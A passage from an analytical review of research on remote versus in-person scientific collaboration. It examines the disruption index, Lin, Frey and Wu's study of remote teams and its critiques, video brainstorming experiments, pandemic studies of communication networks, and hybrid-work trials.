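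A more informative study would combine Salazar Miranda and Claudel's method with Lee and colleagues' attention to authorship. It would compare the papers that each laboratory began before and after a renovation moved students nearer to or further from their supervisors. It would also need to count projects that never reached a journal and allow several years for citations to accumulate. Even then, citation counts wouldn't reflect errors that a supervisor caught before publication, unless catching them also made the paper more widely used.

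Emanuel and colleagues' study of code reviews is more useful than the Harvard citations for deciding where to put a new student, because it followed teams before and after they separated and found that newcomers lost the most feedback.

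## Whether remote teams produce fewer disruptive papers and patents

A paper can collect thousands of citations for carrying out an established idea well, so citation counts are a poor guide to originality. Many researchers instead measure originality with the disruption index, D. By this measure, teams spread over several cities do slightly less disruptive work than teams in one city. The difference is much smaller than the best-known figures suggest, and some or perhaps all of it may be an artefact of the index.

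### How the disruption index works

Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017 to study patents, and Wu, Wang and Evans applied it to scientific papers two years later. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, give the formula as

$$D = \frac{a - b}{a + b + c}$$

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *c* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper itself. D can range from −1 to 1. If people cite a paper without its sources, it has apparently replaced them as the place to start. If they cite it together with its sources, it has apparently added to an existing line of work.

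Suppose that 100 later papers cite a paper, one or more of its references, or both. Twelve cite only the paper, eight cite it together with one of its references, and 80 cite only the references. D is then (12 − 8)/100 = 0.04. If four of the twelve had also cited one of the references, *a* would be 8, *b* would be 12, and D would be −0.04.

The 80 papers that cite only the references affect the size of D but not its sign, because D is above zero whenever *a* is larger than *b*. If there were 480 such papers, D would be 4/500 = 0.008, which is smaller but still positive. This matters because the largest study of remote teams counts every paper with D above zero as disruptive.

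That study, *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023), gives two examples of scores. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, in the top 1%. The 2001 human genome paper, which Watson also worked on, scores −0.017, in the bottom 6%, so very few papers can score far below zero. The genome paper was enormously useful, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant. Chen and colleagues mention a 1995 experiment on Bose–Einstein condensation that also scores low despite its many citations, because people who cite it nearly always cite Bose's and Einstein's original work from 1924 as well.

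### How large the gap is

Lin, Frey and Wu analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They classed a team as onsite if all its members were in one city, and as remote if they were in two or more. An author at the University of Pittsburgh and one at Carnegie Mellon University, also in Pittsburgh, count as 0 km apart, and an author in Pittsburgh and one at MIT count as 916 km apart.

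The share of papers that were disruptive (D above zero) fell from 28% for onsite teams to 22% for teams whose members were on average more than 600 km apart. For patents, it fell from 67% to 55%. Citations in the first five years, however, rose with distance.

These figures come from the accepted manuscript, and press reports on the published article agree with them. APS Physics' *Disruptive Discoveries More Likely between Scientists Who Meet Face to Face* reports drops in the disruption score of 6% for papers and 12% for patents, although these numbers match the percentage-point falls in the share of disruptive work. Scientific American's *How to Make Hybrid Work a Success, according to Science* reports a fall of about 20% in the probability of disruption, which is roughly the relative fall from 28% to 22%. Neither article mentions how much the gap shrinks when Lin and colleagues compare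 similar teams.

The table shows the estimated difference between remote and onsite teams in the share of work with D above zero. Each row keeps the controls from the rows above it.

| Control added | Papers (percentage points) | Patents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.8 | −7.5 |
| Team size | −3.8 | −7.1 |
| Before or after 2000 | −2.6 | −7.6 |
| Field | −2.6 | −5.8 |
| Individual author or inventor | −1.5 | −0.5 |
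| Career age, mix of disciplines, weak ties | −0.9 | −0.8 |

The gap shrinks by more than four fifths in both columns, though the last two rows use somewhat different samples from the rest. For patents, the largest drop comes from comparing each inventor's remote work with their own onsite work. Most of the patent gap therefore reflects which inventors join remote teams rather than how an inventor's work changes when they join one.

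With all the controls, Lin and colleagues predict that 20.4% of papers by onsite teams have D above zero, compared with 19.5% for teams more than 600 km apart, or about nine fewer disruptive papers per 1,000. For patents, the figures are 58.2% and 56.5%. The difference for papers is statistically significant, but almost any difference would be in a sample of over 13 million. In the same regression, each additional author lowers the share of disruptive papers by 1.5 points, so spreading a team over several cities appears to matter less than adding one more person.

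The patent data also locate inventors by where they live, so two engineers who share an office but live in different towns count as a remote team. This probably explains why 75% of patent teams count as remote, and why 70% of those have an average distance of no more than 200 km. Comparing teams at 0 km with teams more than 600 km apart mostly avoids this problem, because people who live that far apart rarely share an office. That may be why this comparison gives a gap of 1.7 points, about twice the 0.8 points in the table.

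Lin and colleagues also checked whether remote teams' papers were less disruptive because of distance itself or because calls are hard to schedule across time zones. D was above zero for 28% of papers by onsite teams, 24% by remote teams within one time zone, and 22% by teams in different time zones. Time zones may add to the problem, but these are raw percentages, and teams that cross time zones probably differ in other ways too.

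### Who conceives the research

Lin and colleagues argue that a new idea is hard to put into words at first, so the people developing it need to talk often and in person. Once they have a written plan, they can divide the work between cities. In Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023), Wu says, "We can divide many things, but not ideas". The explanation fits a laboratory experiment by Brucks and Levav, in which pairs on video calls thought of fewer ideas than pairs in the same room.

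To test this, Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 statements from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* describing who did what. They then looked at 21,373 scientists who had published with both onsite and remote teams. The table shows how often these scientists contributed to each task.

| Task | In onsite teams | In remote teams |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
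| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that scientists move from conceptual to technical work when they join a remote team. But data analysis, which Lin and colleagues class as technical, also falls by 8 points. The figures suggest that each person in a remote team takes on fewer kinds of task, with the exception of experiments.

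Remote teams are also larger, and in a larger team a smaller share of members can help conceive the project. Controlling for team size, field and period reduces the fall in conceiving research from 12 points to 5.4. Lin and colleagues also followed 15,294 pairs of scientists who had worked together both onsite and remotely. They conceived research together on 33.5% of their onsite papers and 28.3% of their remote ones, and the controls reduce that gap to 2 points.

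Differences in seniority made remote partners less likely to conceive research together. The probability was 33% for remote coauthors with similar citation counts, but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In onsite teams, it stayed at about 34% whatever the difference. Wu suggests in Scientific American that a junior researcher finds it easier to raise an idea with a professor in a hallway than to get a reply to an email.

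Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the onsite figure may partly reflect students working with their supervisors. A student and supervisor usually plan a project together as part of the training, whereas a junior scientist in another city may be on the paper because the senior author needed someone to run a particular test. These two pairs would differ even if all four people worked in one building.

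Comparing the same pairs over time deals with some of this, but people's careers also change when they move. Wu told APS Physics that someone who moves away goes "from being the brains of the project to being the muscle". This may well happen when a new PhD leaves for a job elsewhere, but she may also be saving her best ideas for her own laboratory while she finishes old projects with her former supervisor. She would then be conceiving less research with him but no less overall. The contribution statements also don't establish that a paper is more disruptive when more of its authors help to conceive it.

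### Did the penalty disappear after 2010?

A year before the *Nature* paper, Frey co-wrote *Disrupting Science*, a working paper with a much more optimistic conclusion about recent remote work. In it, Chen, Frey and Presidente studied about 13 million research teams that published between 1961 and 2020. The University of Oxford announced the findings in *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*.

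They defined a team as an identical set of authors and counted it as distributed if its members were not all at the same institution. Comparing different teams, they found that distributed ones were 2 percentage points less likely to do disruptive work. When they instead compared the same team before and after its members separated, a form of difference-in-differences, the estimate fell to 0.6 points, against a base rate of 10.2%. The paper's introduction gives around 2 points as the effect of a split, but that figure comes from the comparison between different teams.

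The two Oxford papers use different definitions, but their average results are close. The fall from 20.4% to 19.5% in the *Nature* paper is a relative decline of 4%, and the fall of 0.6 percentage points from 10.2% in the other paper is a relative decline of 6%.

| | Chen and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Team members are apart if they are at | Different institutions | Addresses in different cities |
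| Work is disruptive if D is | In the top 10% | Above zero |
| Main comparison | The same team before and after a split | The same person in onsite and remote teams |
| Other controls | Field in each year | Team size, field, before or after 2000, career age, disciplines, weak ties |
| Covers patents | No | Yes |
| Most recent result | Positive after 2015 | Negative after 2000 |

The studies disagree about recent years. Chen and colleagues found that separation reduced disruption until 2010. The estimate was positive from 2010, but not statistically significant until 2015. They suggest that better remote-work technology explains the change, since tools such as Zoom, Slack and Google Drive appeared between 2012 and 2013.

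The *Nature* paper doesn't rule out such a reversal, because its regressions divide time only at the year 2000. For papers, the estimated penalty was 1.3 points before 2000 and 0.8 points afterwards. That later average could hide a positive effect after 2015. Another reason for the disagreement, according to *Scientific American*, is that the working paper follows teams that started onsite and then separated. Their members already know each other well, so they may cope with distance better than people who have always worked apart.

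Chen and colleagues tested the technology explanation with data on broadband. Separation did less harm to teams in countries with more broadband subscriptions per person, although this result is significant only at the 10% level. Their estimates imply an effect of

$$-0.010 + 0.016 \times \text{subscriptions per person}$$

on the probability of disruptive work. The highest value in their data is 0.617 subscriptions per person, which gives an effect of almost exactly zero. Even the best broadband would therefore only cancel the penalty, and something else would have to explain why the effect became positive.

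Chen and colleagues found a possible explanation in where people moved. After 2010, separation was more favourable for teams whose members had moved to higher-ranked universities. They suggest that the person who moves picks up ideas from new colleagues and can now pass them on to the old team by video. Researchers also tend to get better jobs when their work is going well, which would produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found that a team's disruptiveness in the two years before or after didn't predict whether its members were apart.

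The larger doubt about the reversal is that the papers behind it were so recent. The data end in 2020, so a paper from 2018 had only about two years to collect citations. When a paper has few citations, one or two more can turn D from positive to negative. Comparing papers from the same field and year removes the average effect of this, but it doesn't help if papers from distributed teams get noticed sooner, perhaps because two departments publicise them. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) used data from 2025 and excluded everything published from 2020 onwards because it hadn't had enough time to gather citations. The same standard would have excluded most of the papers from after 2015.

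When the same team separated, citations to its work also fell by 6%. Distant teams may therefore be cited more because of the partners they choose, as with the collaborations between universities that Jones and colleagues studied.

### Missing references

D depends on a database listing a paper's references correctly. If the database lists none, it can't count any later papers as citing those references, so *b* and *c* are both zero and D = *a*/*a* = 1. A paper with a missing reference list therefore gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it.

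In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found many such entries in the data behind Park, Leahey and Funk's well-known claim that science has become less disruptive over the decades. A plotting mistake had left these entries out of the graphs, but the analysis still included them. *Nature* published the critique in August 2026 under a milder title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption* (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026).

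The size of the problem is disputed. *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation*, published by Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of the critics work, reports that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that a substantial decline remains even when they use the critics' dataset, metric and exclusion rules.

The same fault could affect comparisons by distance. Older records are more likely to lack references, and older papers are more likely to come from a single city. Lin and colleagues control for whether a paper appeared before or after 2000, but this puts a paper from 1965 in the same group as one from 1995. They list several filters for their sample, such as requiring an affiliation for every author, but none that excludes papers with missing references.

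Missing references could account for the whole adjusted gap of 0.9 points in papers if papers with missing references were only 1.1 percentage points more common among onsite papers than among comparable remote ones. About 20% of papers have D above zero anyway, so each percentage point of papers with missing references raises the share with D above zero by about 0.8 points. Nobody can tell from the published results whether the difference between onsite and remote papers is that large.

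### Longer reference lists and team size

Long reference lists, by contrast, push D down. Suppose anyone who cites a paper has a 3% chance of also citing each of that paper's references, independently of the others. With *n* references, the chance of citing none of them is 0.97ⁿ. This is 54% for 20 references, so *a* should be larger than *b* and D should be positive. For 25 references it is 47%, so D should be negative. The five extra references make the paper look less disruptive, even though its central idea is the same.

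Huang and Xie found this pattern in 47 million papers. Average D fell steeply as reference lists grew, turned negative at about 11 references and levelled off near zero after about 30. When they shuffled the citations at random, which removes any real information about disruption, about 85% of the decline remained. But average D never turned negative in the shuffled data, because almost no papers cited another paper together with its references. The shuffling shows that average scores are unreliable for comparing groups whose reference lists differ in length. It is weaker evidence against counting papers with D above zero.

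Huang and Xie examined the 2019 finding by Wu, Wang and Evans that small teams are more disruptive than large ones. Lingfei Wu also coauthored the *Nature* paper on remote teams, which uses the same index, D. Larger teams cite more references, so Huang and Xie randomly removed references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single-author papers. D then rose with team size instead of falling. This procedure may overcorrect, since a short list usually includes the most important earlier work, while a random selection from a long list may leave it out. Huang and Xie treat the procedure as a diagnostic and don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

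They then devised a new measure, called 1D, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. Average 1D rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They checked the measure on papers that had won Nobel Prizes and other recognition. A recognised paper had a 94% to 98% chance of outscoring an ordinary one on 1D, depending on the award. On the standard index, the chance was between 26% and 79% (50% is no better than a coin toss).

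That improvement is striking, but part of it may come from how often these papers are cited. Suppose two papers both cite a reference that has 500 citations, and 10% of the papers citing each one also cite that reference. If the first paper has 1,000 citations, its score against the reference is (900 − 100)/(900 + 100 + 400) = 0.57. If the second has 10 citations, its score is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1 + 499) = 0.02. Later authors treat the two papers the same way, but the one with more citations scores far higher. Prize-winning papers have many citations, and so do papers by large teams.

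Huang and Xie report that Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) had already found that the disadvantage of large teams mostly disappears after controlling for the number of references and citations. The evidence against the original team-size result is therefore fairly strong, but the claim that large teams are more disruptive depends on a new measure.

None of these critics reran the comparison by distance. Holst and colleagues examined the trend over time, and Huang and Xie examined team size. Their work still gives reasons to doubt a gap of 0.9 points. Lin and colleagues controlled for the number of authors but not the number of references, and a remote team may cite more than an onsite team of the same size. In their data, 36% of remote teams combined disciplines, compared with 29% of onsite teams, so remote authors may have more than one literature to cover.

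Simply replacing D with 1D would be a poor test because distant teams get more citations, which could raise their 1D scores without making their ideas any newer. A better test would remove records without references and compare papers from the same year with equally long reference lists and similar numbers of citations.

Some of the evidence in the *Nature* paper doesn't depend on citations. Lin and colleagues found that 0.40% of papers by onsite teams introduced a new scientific concept, compared with 0.32% of papers by remote teams. For patents that introduced a new technology code, the shares were 3.33% and 3.22%. The remote share for papers is a fifth lower, which is too large a difference to dismiss, but these are raw percentages, and controls removed most of the gap in D. A specialist interviewed by Science Media Centre Spain advised against reading too much into the study because published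 work varies so much in quality, though he or she considers face-to-face encounters vital in science.

### Distance or the choice of project

Even if we could measure originality perfectly, a gap in originality between onsite and remote teams wouldn't show that distance caused it. Some projects need people in many places. A clinical trial may recruit patients at twenty hospitals to find out whether a known drug works in a new group. Its authors will be far apart, and its paper will build on earlier trials of the drug. Moving all the authors to one city would make the trial harder to run and wouldn't make the paper more disruptive.

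Comparing the same scientist's local and remote projects doesn't solve this problem, because the projects themselves may differ. For example, a biologist may pursue her riskiest idea with the colleague next door and contribute a standard analysis to a project abroad. Following the same team is better, but a team that has separated may be publishing follow-ups to work it did in the same place. Chen and colleagues found that teams became less disruptive the longer they had worked together. Their estimate for remote collaboration stayed similar when they allowed for this, so the age of the partnership is probably not the whole explanation.

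Forced moves like those at Jussieu would be a more convincing test. But Catalini judged the quality of joint papers there by citations, not disruption, and the two can go in opposite directions, as they do in the *Nature* paper.

Lin and colleagues recommend assigning projects that aim for a breakthrough to onsite teams and incremental ones to distributed teams. Their adjusted results only weakly support this advice. If a researcher's best potential partner lives in another city, the better match could easily matter more than nine extra disruptive papers in a thousand.

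The results also can't settle whether people should share an office. Lin and colleagues count two authors at opposite ends of London as onsite, although the pair may meet no more often than coauthors who take a train between cities. If a ten-minute walk matters as much to scientists as it did to the software engineers in Emanuel and colleagues' study, many teams counted as onsite in the *Nature* paper are remote in practice, and the benefit of sharing a building could be larger than the measured gap.

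Addresses can also make a team look remote when its members worked together. Two people may develop an idea in the same laboratory and publish it after one has moved away. If their paper is disruptive, it will make remote teams look more disruptive than they are. Chen and colleagues raised this problem and repeated their analysis without medicine, where trials can delay publication for years. The effect of separation was at least as large.

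The *Nature* study is also less informative about AI than about most sciences. Lin and colleagues used only journal articles and left out 4.8 million conference papers, because citation habits may differ between the two. Much machine learning research appears at conferences, so most of it falls outside their sample.

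## Experiments on meeting in person and by video

Studies of finished papers can't easily separate the effect of distance from the effect of researchers' choice of partner and project. An experiment can avoid this problem by pairing people at random and assigning each pair to meet in person or by video. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav, business-school researchers at Columbia and Stanford, did this in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022). Pairs who met in person thought of about 15% more ideas than pairs who met by video, but the video pairs were at least as good at choosing which idea to pursue.

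### Frisbees, bubble wrap and new products

The laboratory experiment had 602 participants (*Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*, Scientific American). Each pair had five minutes to think of creative uses for a frisbee or bubble wrap, then one minute to pick their best idea. Judges scored the ideas for novelty and value (*The cost of Zoom*, Axios, 2022). In-person pairs produced 14% more ideas than pairs on video, according to *Videoconferencing hinders creativity, study finds* (Collen and Lawler, 2022). *Thinking Inside the Box* (Andrews, 2022), an article from Levav's business school, puts the difference at 15% to 20%.

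Brucks and Levav then repeated the comparison with 1,490 engineers who worked for a telecommunications company in Finland, Hungary, India, Israel and Portugal. The engineers had a real incentive because the company could develop their ideas into products. The in-person pairs again had about 15% more ideas. Their ideas also varied more and got higher ratings for originality. Results were about the same in all five countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study* (2022).

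Brucks and Levav excluded a sixth group, engineers in Poland who met in a hotel conference room. Collen and Lawler report that these engineers often ignored the instructions and were preoccupied with the coffee and cookies. Excluding them was sensible, but the decision depended on how people behaved after the experiment began, which slightly weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

The Independent's *Zoom meetings generate fewer creative ideas, study finds* reports that, among the engineers, in-person pairs' best ideas also scored higher than video pairs' best ideas. Longer lists alone probably don't explain this. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of 20 ideas would average 95.2, and the best of 23 would average 95.8. Unless outstanding ideas are much rarer than an even spread implies, the in-person lists must have been better in some other way, perhaps by being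 more varied.

Yet the engineers who met in person did not submit better ideas. Outside experts judged that pairs on video picked the better option slightly more often. Video pairs in the laboratory also chose better, although Axios describes this evidence as preliminary. In-person pairs apparently had better ideas to choose from, so a company might keep more of the benefit of meeting in person if it collected the full lists and asked someone else to choose.

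### Does a screen narrow attention?

Brucks and Levav think that people on a video call concentrate on the screen, and that this visual focus narrows their thinking. They tested this by having 151 pairs work in rooms with ten props, including a bowl of lemons and a large house plant. Participants on video looked at their partner for almost twice as long as those meeting in person, looked around the room less, and remembered fewer props. People who looked around more or remembered more props tended to have more ideas.

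Random assignment makes it clear that video changed where people looked. It doesn't establish that looking around gave them ideas, because nobody told some pairs to look around and others not to. People who think of more ideas may also tend to look around more. Comparing calls with the camera on and off would be a better test. Brucks recommends turning the camera off while thinking of ideas, but her evidence is anecdotal, from students who told her they felt freer.

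Awkwardness is a less likely explanation. Andrews reports that an analysis of what participants said to each other found as much trust and social connection on video as in person.

### From a five-minute task to research

Thinking of uses for a frisbee requires no specialist knowledge, and nobody has to find out whether the idea works. The engineers' task was closer to research. According to CORDIS's *Do virtual meetings kill creativity?*, Brucks takes their results as a sign that the penalty isn't limited to simple tasks and won't disappear with practice. Both experiments, however, gave people a partner and a question. Unlike Boudreau and colleagues, who randomised whom researchers met, Brucks and Levav randomised only how an assigned pair talked, so their results don't measure the difficulty of finding a partner.

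Researchers also work on an idea for months after the first conversation. A group that already has more promising ideas than it can test loses little if a meeting produces 13 ideas instead of 15. The loss matters more to a group that is stuck, or that needs one unusually good idea.

IZA's *In-person collaboration boosts creativity in virtual teams* reports a similar experiment by Grund, Harbring and Klinkenberg, which supports the main finding. In two phases, 122 two-person teams thought of unusual uses for objects such as tin cans. Teams that met in person did better than those that met only online. Teams that had worked together in person also did better in a later online phase than teams that had never met. This gives some support to meeting at the start of a project and then working remotely, although a two-phase experiment can't show whether the benefit would last for a year of research.

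However, a 2020 laboratory study by Grözinger and colleagues found no difference between video and face-to-face meetings, according to Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2024), in *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work*. The disadvantage of video probably depends on the task.

### What MIT's researchers lost when the campus closed

The pandemic made it possible to study whether people meet at all, which these short experiments left out. MIT halted in-person research on 23 March 2020, so its researchers did not choose when to separate. Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, analysed the email of 2,834 MIT researchers over 18 months. They counted two people as connected on a given day if each had emailed the other, and called the connection a weak tie if the two shared no other contacts in that day's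 network.

The number of weak ties fell by 6.2% when the campus closed. New weak ties, between people whom the records had not previously connected by a weak tie, fell by 38.7%, or about 38 fewer each weekday across the whole group. Researchers' contacts also changed less from one week to the next. But the total number of email connections didn't change significantly, either within research units or between them.

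Carmody and colleagues estimate a cumulative loss of 5,110 weak ties by July 2021, or about 1.8 per researcher. (Their abstract gives more than 4,800.) This total seems to be the sum of the average daily shortfalls in each of about 70 weeks, so it could count the same missing contact many times. If so, there were roughly 70 fewer weak ties on a typical day, compared with about 900 before the closure. That is a real loss, but much smaller than a permanent loss of nearly two contacts per researcher.

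Lockdown also brought stress and closed schools, either of which could have reduced contact with people outside a researcher's usual circle. To separate these effects from the loss of proximity, the study compared pairs of researchers by the distance between their campus offices. The decline in new weak ties was statistically significant only between researchers in different laboratories within 150 metres of each other. There is little reason to think that childcare problems mainly affected contact between neighbouring laboratories, so the pattern suggests that the decline came from the loss of chance meetings.

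New weak ties within the same laboratory increased, probably because colleagues emailed the quick questions they used to ask at the bench. The same switch to email should have increased new weak ties between neighbouring laboratories too, so the decline there may understate how much contact they lost.

The comparison still has weaknesses. Carmody and colleagues used weekend emails to predict what weekday emails would have looked like without the closure, and they had only about three months of earlier data for this. Their estimate of the total loss of new weak ties by July 2021 is so imprecise that there may have been no loss. The sudden fall in March 2020 is clear, but they didn't measure whether it led to fewer joint papers.

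When the campus reopened in September 2021, many laboratories allowed people in for at most three days a week. The number of weak ties rose more sharply than at the start of the previous autumn, and a larger share of the new ties than expected formed between researchers who worked near each other. But the total number of new weak ties was no higher than predicted from the previous year, when the university was still mostly remote. The follow-up lasted less than two months, while limits on shared meals and travel were still in force, so it can't show whether three days a week would eventually have been enough.

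### More separate groups at Microsoft

Microsoft sent its employees home in the same month. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, by Yang, Holtz and colleagues, used data on the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 US employees. A difference-in-differences analysis compared former office workers with employees who already worked from home. The latter also went through the pandemic, but their place of work didn't change.

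Remote work reduced the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter. Connections within groups became denser. Employees also added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. The MIT researchers' contacts similarly became more repetitive.

Working from home cut total time in meetings and calls by 5%. Many people remember having more meetings in 2020, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the pandemic rather than to remote work. Remote work also shifted communication towards email and instant messages, and they think this makes complex information harder to convey.

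The comparison group was also partly affected, because employees who already worked from home suddenly had colleagues who did so too. Yang and colleagues therefore estimated the effects of a person's own remote work and of their colleagues' remote work separately. For many outcomes, the two mattered about equally, so someone who returns to a half-empty office may recover only part of what they lost. Similarly, Emanuel and colleagues found that one distant colleague on a software team reduced feedback among teammates who still sat together.

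According to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*, the data cover only December 2019 to June 2020. Most of these employees had only a few months to develop new habits, and the study measured whom they contacted rather than what they produced.

### Employees' ideas at home and in hybrid work

Gibbs and colleagues measured output more directly. HCL Technologies, an Indian IT company, has an online system where employees can suggest improvements for the company or its clients. Supervisors and executives review each idea, and clients rate some of them. The study followed more than 48,000 employees as they moved from working in the office to working from home, and then to a hybrid arrangement that split their time between the two.

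The table shows the level during office work and the estimated changes afterwards. An asterisk marks changes that are significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Office | Change at home | Change in hybrid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per 1,000 employees per month | 9 | +1 | −6* |
| Company accepted the idea | 86.7% | −6.7 points | −6.2 points |
| Company shared the idea with a client | 92.6% | −9.0 points* | −0.1 points |
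| Client rated the idea highly | 63.6% | −18.3 points* | −17.6 points |

Employees working from home submitted as many ideas as before, but clients liked them less. In hybrid work, employees submitted fewer ideas. The evidence that working from home lowered the quality of ideas is weak. The estimated fall in clients' high ratings is almost the same in both arrangements, and only the home estimate is significant because the hybrid one is less precise. The home result also depends on which months the analysis includes. Gibbs and colleagues conclude only that working from home didn't improve the quality of ideas.

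The fall in quantity during hybrid work is more robust, though its size is uncertain. Employees submitted 9 ideas per 1,000 people per month before hybrid work and 7 during it, a fall of 22%. The regression estimates a fall of 6 ideas, which would be two thirds. It compares hybrid months with what a steady trend and seasonal patterns would have predicted, and adjusts for which employees and teams were involved. These adjustments matter a lot because the whole company changed its arrangements at once, leaving no comparison group.

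Gibbs and colleagues suspect that hybrid work is hard to coordinate. If half the team is in the office and half at home, a conversation in the office kitchen leaves out the people at home, and arranging a call takes longer. Submissions fell most in teams whose members differed widely in how often they came in. But they also fell in teams whose members had similar habits, and most of those teams worked entirely from home, so coordination within the team can't be the whole explanation. Losing contact with other teams may also have contributed.

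These results don't contradict the brainstorming experiments, even though HCL's employees didn't submit fewer ideas when working from home. Brucks and Levav counted every idea a pair thought of in a few minutes, whereas HCL's employees submitted only ideas they considered worth writing up, about one per person every nine years when they worked in the office. Developing new ideas also wasn't central to these employees' jobs, whereas it is for researchers.

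### A randomised trial of hybrid work

The best evidence in favour of hybrid work comes from Trip.com, a Shanghai travel company. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports on a six-month trial there with 1,612 employees, about half of them in technical jobs. Employees born on odd-numbered days of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others had to come in every day.

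Over the six months, 7.2% of the office group quit, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group. The hybrid group was also more satisfied with its work. The two groups' first performance reviews differed by at most about 0.14 of a grade on a five-grade scale, and the trial ruled out a difference of more than 10% in the lines of code that engineers wrote. It found no evidence of a difference in promotions. These are strong results for an employer, because replacing someone who leaves is expensive.

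These results are less informative about collaboration. On Wednesdays and Fridays, people in the office group were working with colleagues who might be at home. If this made work slightly worse for both groups, comparing them would show no difference. The Microsoft results suggest that such effects on colleagues can be large.

The difference in where people worked was also modest. Employees with the option worked from home on roughly 45% of the days they were allowed to, or about one day a week. After the trial, Trip.com extended the policy to everyone, so the reviews from the next year and a half compare two groups that were both allowed to work from home, and can't show the effect of two years of hybrid work.

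Bloom and colleagues measured innovation only through the scores managers gave for tasks described with words such as "R&D" or "innovation". They didn't count new ideas, new collaborators or contacts between teams. The company excluded interns and new employees on probation from the experiment because it considered learning on site especially important for them. Bloom and colleagues are unsure whether the results would hold for people who come in one day a week or less.

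### Conferences on a screen

Many researchers first meet at conferences, so moving conferences online could do more harm than moving meetings between people who already know each other. The first evidence was favourable to video. Emma Zajdela and colleagues studied Scialog, a series of small conferences that assigns scientists to discussion sessions to encourage them to form teams. When the pandemic moved the series online, the researchers expected fewer collaborations, but Zajdela said this "wasn't the case", according to Advanced Science News' *Computer model determines how conferences can be primed for collaboration*.

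Talking in a session predicted later collaboration more strongly online than in person. Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money?* (2022) explains that online participants could meet potential teammates only in their assigned sessions. At a conference in person, two people in different sessions could still meet over dinner, so the result doesn't mean that video is better at starting collaborations. An online conference can create teams if the organisers choose who talks to whom, but it is less suited to introducing people whom no organiser would have thought to put together.

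A later study by Zajdela, Danny Abrams and others, *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), compared five virtual conferences with four in-person ones, covering more than 12,000 pairs of potential collaborators. Northwestern University's *Study reveals why in-person conferences still matter in a virtual world* (2025) presents it as a case for meeting in person. But nobody assigned the formats at random, and scientists who met online during the pandemic may have had more or less time or money for new projects than those who met in person.

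Surveys also support meeting in person, though they record what people felt rather than whom they ended up working with. In *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, 58% of respondents said that the pandemic had made it harder to find collaborators. They reported slightly less damage to existing collaborations. At a 2024 conference on microbes described in *MEEhubs2024*, people could attend online or gather at local sites, and those online reported fewer scientific discussions. However, some of those at the local sites already knew many of the people there, so gathering locally reduced travel but also limited how many new people they could meet.

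### Which work to do in person

Randomised experiments support meeting in person to think of ideas, but the advantage is small enough that travel won't always be worthwhile. If ideas came at a steady rate, a pair on video could match the number from an hour's meeting in person by talking for nine more minutes, so that advantage alone hardly justifies a flight. A flight makes more sense if the visitors also meet people they would never have thought to call, since the pandemic reduced new contacts far more than video calls reduced ideas in Brucks and Levav's experiments.

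It seems that people don't need to travel to choose among ideas. A group could list possible projects in person, then discuss by video a week later which to pursue. The week in between would also give people time to check whether an idea has been tried, which participants who had one minute to choose couldn't do.

There is no comparable experiment on carrying out research, which takes up most of a project. Lin and colleagues argue that remote teams can divide tasks once they have a plan, and the Trip.com trial suggests that experienced staff can do much of their work at home for a day or so each week. The same may not be true of a new student. Trip.com kept its newest employees out of the trial, and among the software engineers, the new and young ones lost the most feedback when their offices closed.

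## What researchers gain from colleagues who are not their coauthors

A spillover is a benefit a person gets from a colleague without a joint project, such as an engineer's comments on a teammate's code. Many economists believe spillovers are large enough that a researcher who joins a strong department or hub will produce more, even without coauthoring with anyone there. Studies of colleagues' sudden departures give this claim little support for established researchers but much more for students.

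### Why strong departments look productive

Members of strong departments publish more on average, partly because those departments hire people who already publish a lot. Suppose a department has 20 researchers who each write three papers a year. One retires, and the department replaces her with a star who writes eight. The star's reputation attracts better applicants, so the department replaces the next four people who leave with recruits who write five each. Average output rises 22%, from 3 papers to 3.65, even though the 15 remaining original members write no more than before.

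In *Why Stars Matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl found that hiring a star didn't raise the output of a department's existing members overall. Output rose among those who worked on topics related to the star's but fell among the rest. The main benefit was that the department's later recruits were better, especially at middle-ranked institutions.

Shared resources can also look like spillovers. If a university buys a better microscope or cuts teaching hours, everyone in the department may publish more, whether or not they talk to each other. Economists therefore look for cases where researchers left for reasons unrelated to the work of the colleagues who stayed.

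### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that it used to dismiss Jewish scientists from German universities. In *Peer effects in science* (2011), the economist Fabian Waldinger studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed, using data from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that losing colleagues in the same department reduced a scientist's productivity, even when those colleagues were outstanding.

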